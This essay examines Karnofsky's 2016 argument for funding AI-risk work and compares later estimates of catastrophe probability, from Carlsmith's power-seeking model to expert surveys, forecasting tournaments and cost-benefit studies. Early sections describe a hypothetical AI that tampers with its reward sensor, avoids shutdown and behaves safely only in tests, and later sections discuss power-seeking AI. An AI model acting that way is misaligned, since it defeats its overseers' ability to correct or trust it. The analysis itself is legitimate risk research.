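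Karnofsky admitted that this group was small and unrepresentative, and he didn't expect his essay to convince outsiders. Some prominent researchers disagreed. Andrew Ng, for example, had compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars, and said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about certain forms of advanced AI, but found no systematic argument for Ng's view. He also accepted that early AI researchers had been overoptimistic, and that he might well have believed them at the time.

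In his defence, he named findings that would have lowered his figure, including a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, lower estimates from his advisers, or later dates in the surveys. He also gave other technologies worse odds. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

For these reasons he denied that his argument was a case of Pascal's Mugging, in which somebody uses the promise of a vast payoff to justify acting on a tiny or unknown probability. He argued that being unable to prove a probability is very low is no reason to call it reasonably high. Forecasters now tend to expect powerful AI much sooner than they did in 2016, so his estimate of at least 10% no longer looks bold.

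### The size of the stakes

Karnofsky made the case for prioritizing AI in a second essay that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected AI to do good on the whole, for example by improving medical diagnosis and accelerating science. But he could think of no other development that was as likely to be so transformative in that time and had as large a gap between its best and worst outcomes.

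Karnofsky was most worried about misuse and accidents. Authoritarian governments or terrorists could use AI to develop extremely powerful technologies. An AI system could also cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal too effectively. For example, a sufficiently capable system trained to maximise a reward signal might tamper with its reward sensor to always report the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. This behaviour might appear only in a sophisticated system with a lot of access to the real world, so the system could look safe in earlier tests. He gave less attention to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop more gradually and be less catastrophic.

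The accident argument was open to serious doubt. Karnofsky's rough impression was that such a global catastrophe was not very likely, because people would take precautions, and he found wide disagreement among experts about the risk. Some years later, *Future of Humanity Institute's Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reported that Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute, thought such arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many career changes they had motivated. He still supported expanding the field and thought that working on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

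Karnofsky argued that the stakes in AI were so much higher than in American policy that they more than made up for its having only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. He didn't put a figure on them, but a rough calculation shows what the claim requires. Suppose a policy reform is certain to be worth $300 billion a year. The world's economic output in 2016 was around $75 trillion, 250 times as much. The table compares the expected loss of all that output with the value of the reform. Its last column uses an invented 10% chance of catastrophe.

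| Chance that transformative AI arrives | If its arrival always caused catastrophe | If its arrival caused catastrophe 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 times the reform | 2.5 times the reform |
| 1% | 2.5 times the reform | 0.25 times the reform |

AI has the higher stakes in three of the four cases, and counting future generations would raise its figures much further. But Karnofsky gave floors only for the chance that transformative AI would arrive, not for the chance that it would go badly or for how much a grant could reduce that risk. This is the largest gap in the argument, because a small enough number for either could cancel AI's advantage in stakes.

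Garfinkel questioned whether anyone could make much difference. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, he accepted that AI would probably change the world a great deal. But he found it very hard to imagine what individuals in the early days of electricity, the steam engine or steel could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. If AI is similar, it could be enormously important and still be a poor choice for a donor.

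The comparison is weaker if AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, because preventing one would be a lasting benefit. The arguments about accidents and misuse are therefore essential, since the likelihood of great change does not by itself show that a donor can help.

Karnofsky also compared AI with other possible sources of dramatic change, including advances in biology, extremely cheap clean energy, better manufacturing, pandemics and severe climate change. Apart from pandemics, he thought few of them were much more likely than transformative AI in the next 20 years, and he noted that AI could accelerate many of the others. But he hadn't investigated many of these possibilities to his satisfaction, and he had spent a fair amount of time on AI over the previous year. Someone who studies one cause more closely than the others may be better at imagining its most extreme outcomes.

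### Neglect, and the problem of tractability

The field was small when *GiveWell's Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (2015)* surveyed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had given $10 million to another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, to distribute to researchers. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that the much larger field of mainstream AI research gave people little incentive to work on long-term risks, and that few people at the organisations focused on those risks had much experience in mainstream research.

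But the cause was quickly attracting money and attention. Funders had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and Musk was focusing on OpenAI's efforts to reduce the risks. Karnofsky accepted that AI companies and researchers might eventually cover everything he hoped to fund. Funders looking for neglected causes face this problem in general, because evidence that persuades one of them may persuade others at the same time.

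Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away, and that preparing for such a distant and poorly understood technology could easily be futile. In a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of MIRI, he had compared some of its work to trying to "design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

He became more hopeful for two reasons. Transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods researchers were using in 2016 might still be relevant. He had also learned of technical problems that people could already work on, such as designing systems that learn what people value, don't tamper with their own rewards, and detect when conditions differ from those in training.

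Karnofsky thought funding this research could bring more technically skilled people into the field, who might be important later, even if the research itself proved useless. That is reasonable, and philanthropists have often helped new fields to grow. But this argument makes the programme hard to test, because a funder can defend almost any failed project by saying it trained someone. Karnofsky partly answered this by saying that the field would grow best if the people he supported were doing good and plausibly useful work.

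He concluded that there was a "reasonable amount of potential", and that AI was important and neglected enough to make it a priority. This is fair if tractability is merely low, since very large stakes can compensate for that. But if additional money makes no difference, a grant can't be justified, no matter how neglected the cause is or how large the stakes are.

### From critic to advocate

Karnofsky had known about these arguments since 2007, and for years he declined to support the main organisation making them, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). A GiveWell blog post (2010) gave his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. But he didn't think the institute was a good opportunity for donors.

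In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) raised three main objections. The first was to the institute's hope of building an extremely powerful AI with "friendly" goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them and learn from the results.

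He also argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Advanced AI could be a "tool" that calculates and explains the best action without carrying it out, much as Google Maps works out and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. An "agent", by contrast, acts on its own conclusions. Finally, he thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

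In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator gave a practical reason to doubt that people would keep using AI only as a tool. At work, he would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. Users have an incentive to turn a tool into an agent, even though the tool may be safer.

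Karnofsky also thought that the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements. Supporters told him that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make it a good investment, but he rejected this as Pascal's Mugging. He was objecting to a particular organisation and a style of argument. He was already interested in the wider problem, and in the same 2012 post he called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively high-potential cause.

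In 2016, he described how he changed his mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that any topic so important would have a community of experts. Since hardly any of these experts endorsed the institute's concerns, he guessed that they had strong counter-arguments and weren't bothering to explain them.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing the risks. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it received much praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed with its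 central concern. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents.

Reports from an early 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him the hidden counter-arguments didn't exist. He decided no established field had real expertise in the subject. Advances in machine learning also weakened his technical objection, because they suggested that an agent might be easier to build than a tool and that its reasoning might be very hard for people to inspect.

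The change was reasonable, but one step along the way was not. After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial. GiveWell's 2015 review treated the letter as a reason for concern whatever the signatories had meant. If they meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they didn't, the letter suggested that well-placed people were failing to examine the problem, which was also a reason to prepare for it. This reasoning fails because an observation can't be evidence for a view if the opposite observation would support it just as much.

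To look for evidence against its view, GiveWell's staff contacted senior computer scientists and read the published criticisms of Bostrom's book, but they found most of the arguments unconvincing. GiveWell concluded in its review that extreme uncertainty, together with the plausibility of the risks and their very large potential stakes, favoured preparing for them. This reasoning is close to ranking causes by their best plausible case. The review gave no minimum probability, but Karnofsky added one the following year.

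Two broader changes of mind helped persuade Karnofsky. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once been highly skeptical of any attempt to improve the world without feedback, meaning chances to try something, see the result and adjust. He then studied the history of philanthropy and found enough people who had succeeded mainly through reasoning and foresight to think their approach worth imitating. He had also come to trust the effective altruism community more.

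He acknowledged that these changes had influenced one another. He saw AI risk as a major case in which effective altruists had noticed something important early, which raised his opinion of their judgement and made him more inclined to believe their arguments about AI. If they were wrong about AI, he would lose part of his reason for trusting them. He considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence.

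### Looking for critics

To test his views, Karnofsky contacted AI researchers who had no strong relationship with Open Philanthropy, and made a particular effort to reach sceptics. By the time of the second May 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of them were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most people seemed generally supportive, and only a couple were highly sceptical. The conversations made Karnofsky slightly more positive about the cause.

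The conversations are weak evidence that the argument was right. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time thinking about the risks, and a few well-known people whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Two of the 25 researchers, or 8%, were strong sceptics. If all ten of the missing researchers were too, the proportion would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. The true figure was probably lower, but the conversations can't rule out this worst case. They do count against the idea that AI researchers all knew of some decisive objection.

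Karnofsky listed reservations about nearly every part of the argument. He called his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive "highly debatable" and acknowledged that his friends and advisers might be an echo chamber. He also acknowledged that others might do the work anyway, that predictions about such a distant technology might be futile, and that catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent.

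He also worried about doing harm. Publicity about the risks could encourage exaggerated news stories and premature regulation, and could make AI researchers hostile to the subject. He didn't list the danger that a safety funder might help speed up AI, which became a prominent criticism after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI the following year.

His 2016 commitment was more limited than the argument might suggest. He saw few grants that were ready to make, so the larger commitment that year was senior staff's time, which was scarcer than money. Open Philanthropy planned to review its progress after about a year and reconsider how to use senior staff's time.

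## Estimating the probability of an extreme AI outcome

Karnofsky's 2016 floor of 10% applied only to the arrival of transformative AI by 2036. To get the probability of a catastrophe, a funder needs a second number as well:

**P(catastrophe) = P(transformative AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)**

Researchers can't estimate either probability from past frequencies, because neither event has happened before. They have instead multiplied guesses about separate steps, surveyed experts, held forecasting tournaments and, most recently, asked AI models. The answers vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by prominent people that run from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Karnofsky at 50%. Some of these estimates are for human extinction and others are for a permanent loss of control, which explains part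 of the spread.

### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy when he made the best-known estimate of the first kind. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them: 65%.
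2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

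**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%**

The third and fifth steps lower the total most. On the third step, Carlsmith worried that developers select systems for good measured behaviour without understanding or directly controlling their objectives. But he also expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems, and developers to fear lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity losing control of the world. Governments and companies might well respond to smaller disasters in time to prevent a larger one.

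The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five figures by 6 to 12 percentage points doubles the answer to about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, he got results from 1% to 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He first published the 5% figure in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

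Critics of this method, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that using many steps makes the estimate too low. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the estimate whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%.

People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. Take four steps that each have a 50% chance. Multiplied together, they give 6%. But perhaps all four depend on how difficult advanced AI is to control. If there is a 50% chance that it is difficult, in which case each step is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each is 10% likely, every step still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all four is then much higher:

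**(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) = 33%**

Carlsmith took the objection seriously, but replied that a short argument can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three steps and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He conceded that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also accepted that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios. His estimate did not cover people misusing AI.

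Two of his doubts suggest a lower probability. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions are usually wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking a much larger group reduces the dependence on one circle of friends. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 9%, to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform humans at every task. These figures estimate the second number in the formula, because respondents were asked to assume that such machines would exist.

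Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The mean was so much higher because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A funder who uses the mean would put the risk about three times as high as a funder who uses the median.

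The researchers who answered may not be typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined, objecting that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics of her methods underestimate how robust it is. But because most of the people invited didn't take part, nobody can be sure what the median for the whole field would be.

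Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. When researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure from the 2023 survey. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

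Survey answers depend on wording even when the respondents are the same. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations being fully automatable only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two events sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

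The definition of "catastrophe" can matter even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a late-2025 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than the roughly $160 billion in losses from Hurricane Katrina.

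*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of open-ended responses, in which researchers mostly worried about more immediate, social problems than extinction. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since a researcher can think extinction unlikely, worry more about misinformation, and still give a probability when asked for one.

Grace ran the AI Impacts survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet available in October 2025. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can share this view on policy while disagreeing widely about the odds of an extreme outcome.

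### Tournaments and panels

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

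Few people changed their minds much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual answers varied far more, ranging from about one in a million to 37% among the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters, leaving out seven people who answered zero.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. When the institute scored the near-term forecasts in 2025, the experts had done better on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all topics. Forecasters who were more worried about long-run risks were not clearly more or less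 accurate than those who were less worried.

Later comparisons also found that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Berger, a former sceptic about his own organisation's work on AI, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

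Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Scores on such tests are evidence about the first number in the formula and only indirectly about the second, so the group's accuracy doesn't establish that its more worried members are right about extinction.

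Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. Her overall estimate of extinction risk is 0.4%, about the same as the median superforecaster's. If rapid progress convinces her that transformative AI is certain to arrive, her overall estimate rises only to 1%. To reach the experts' 3%, she would also have to triple her estimate of the chance that it causes extinction once it arrives. Faster progress is some reason to do so because, as Carlsmith noted, it leaves less time to notice and correct failures, but it is little evidence of whether those failures would be fatal.

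The institute now also runs a standing panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published a solution found by AI to one of the problems in September 2026. If the 60% is spread over 15 years at a constant yearly rate, the chance of this happening in the first year was only about 6%.

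*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose very rapid AI progress, in 2030, as the scenario closest to reality. This much-quoted figure is easy to mistake for the probability that the experts gave to that scenario, and the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces the panel's ninth wave, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. In May and June 2026, the experts put this at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for a similar catastrophe by 2100. Four years of startling progress in AI hadn't produced a higher consensus, though the two groups were different people, so the drop doesn't show that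 anyone became less worried.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models the same sort of question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the median forecast from the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each family. The medians were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When the models assumed unusually fast progress over the following six months, their forecasts for 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

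The models' estimates deserve some attention because the best models matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026. But that test uses ordinary questions whose answers become known. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this accuracy declines on less conventional questions. The models' training data also includes what people have written about AI risk, so the models' agreement with human experts isn't independent confirmation.

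| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |
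| AI models, 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

### Very small probabilities

People find small probabilities hard to express. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but roughly 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

A careful calculation has a different problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were discussing fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minuscule, but an argument can contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake may be much larger than the probability that the argument arrives at. The full probability of a disaster X has two parts:

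**P(X) = P(sound) × P(X if sound) + P(flawed) × P(X if flawed)**

Imagine that a safety analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Analyses of this quality have a serious flaw one time in a thousand, and if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand:

- If the analysis is sound: 0.999 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.000000001
- If the analysis is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

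The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so refining the calculation to give one in a trillion instead of one in a billion would hardly change the total.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that it can be reasonable to put the risk from AI below 1% or so, which some people think nobody should ever do. The essay argues that probabilities in large, complex systems are often very close to 0 or 1, just as the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. It also argues that earlier technological revolutions all slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence.

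The essay is right that the possibility of error doesn't set a fixed minimum on the risk. The formula still gives a tiny risk if a disaster would be very unlikely even when the analysis is wrong. But the coin example shows why such confidence is hard to justify. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the coins are two-headed, then the chance of 20 heads is at least one in 10,000, about a hundred times the textbook answer. We can trust the textbook answer only because we can inspect the coins. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of advanced AI, so an estimate such as LeCun's needs a great deal of support.

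The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 5%, the overall probability is 68%. Allowing for error moves both optimists and pessimists towards the estimate they would give without their main argument.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave an estimate of at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

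Several commentators objected to the numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people were making up a number to avoid thinking through a complicated question. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that the 10% figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also restated Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which makes his warning far more urgent. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warned against this kind of reporting and pointed out that predicting a dangerous capability by some date is different from predicting that it will defeat every safeguard and kill everyone by then.

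The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed version of the case against relying on these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as insurers do, or to a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are feelings expressed as numbers and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on them.

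A good record on other questions is very weak evidence that someone can estimate the probability of rare events. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises forecasters by the square of their error, so a superforecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk a hundredfold and still have an excellent score. Someone who always says 1% when the true chance is one in 10,000 loses only about 0.0001 points per question, while someone who answers 50% to everything loses 0.25.

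Defenders of the numbers reply that describing the risk in words is vaguer and no better supported. Carlsmith published his probabilities because phrases such as "significant risk" make it hard to see what people disagree about. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, in the same week as Hubinger's warning, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. "Meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%. A funder that refuses to give a number is still making a judgement, because if it declines to support work on AI risk, it is acting as though the risk were too small to justify the cost.

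The objection is also stronger against governments than against philanthropists. A government has to justify coercion to citizens who may reject its assumptions, while a donor is spending private money and can act on a judgement that others don't share. Still, a donor can waste the money. In the first section's invented example, a $1 million grant cut the chance of AI killing 8 billion people by one part in a million. It beats a sure grant that prevents 500 deaths only if that chance is higher than:

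**500 / (8 billion × 0.000001) = 6.25%**

The AI grant prevents over 800 deaths in expectation at Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, 240 at the tournament experts' 3%, and 30 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint matters a great deal. If the grant were more effective, the threshold could be low enough that the disagreement would not affect the decision.

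Garfinkel has suggested that AI might stay at the top of a list of worries even if the danger is small, because it is hard to study. When people first hear about a possible threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance, and studying it thoroughly would probably make them less worried. Climate researchers can draw on tested models and historical evidence, but people studying misaligned AI have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may differ greatly from future ones, so their initial worry tends not to shrink.

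Suppose ten threats each start with an estimated probability of 10%. Proper study of any one of them has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, so the average result is still 10%. If researchers study nine, they should expect about eight to drop to 1%. The tenth stays at 10% and now looks much worse than those eight, although nobody has learned anything about it.

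Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. Someone can expect clearer thinking to make AI look less dangerous and still be right to prioritize it, because they can't yet rule out that it would look far more dangerous. In the example, the tenth threat deserves a 10% probability until somebody studies it. But this reply can't justify the 10% that people started with. Garfinkel observed that some people seem to start near 50% and need evidence to lower their estimate, while others, including him, start low and need arguments to raise it. Because there is so little evidence to move either group, much of the disagreement about AI risk may come from these starting points.

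### How the two forecasts have changed since 2016

Evidence that transformative AI may arrive soon has grown a lot since Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of it by 2036. The researchers in the 2023 survey already gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, expected artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. The following month, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

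Both men work for a company that sells AI, and AI with human abilities might take years to transform the economy. But Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast also takes up to three times as long, the date falls between late 2028 and late 2035, still within Karnofsky's 20 years. This pattern in short forecasts may not hold for longer ones, but a 10% chance by 2036 now looks very cautious.

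Forecasts of catastrophe haven't converged in the same way. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%, while the institute's expert panel puts the chance of a much less severe disaster by 2050 at 2%. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

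If progress in AI now lets us treat the first two steps of Carlsmith's argument as certain, so that powerful planning systems are coming and companies want to build them, his 2021 estimate rises from 5% to about 10%. Whether it should be much higher or lower than that depends on the later steps, above all on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether people can contain the ones that do.

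## The size of the stakes, and what one more grant changes

Even if forecasters agreed on the chance of an AI catastrophe, a funder would still need to know how much harm it would do and how much a grant would reduce that chance. The least controversial way to measure the harm is to count only people alive today.

### Counting only people alive today

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

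Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) into a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. They then consider a ten-year American programme of vaccines, protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

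- The disaster would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

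The programme therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, even though the calculation counts only benefits to Americans. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

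The weakest number is the 0.1 points. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the claim but adds no evidence for it. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, so the result is weak evidence of what money spent on AI would achieve.

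The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied AI separately. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single, one-off risk of extinction. His baseline assumptions are:

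- If nobody spends anything, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- One full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and another year's GDP would remove half of what was left.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

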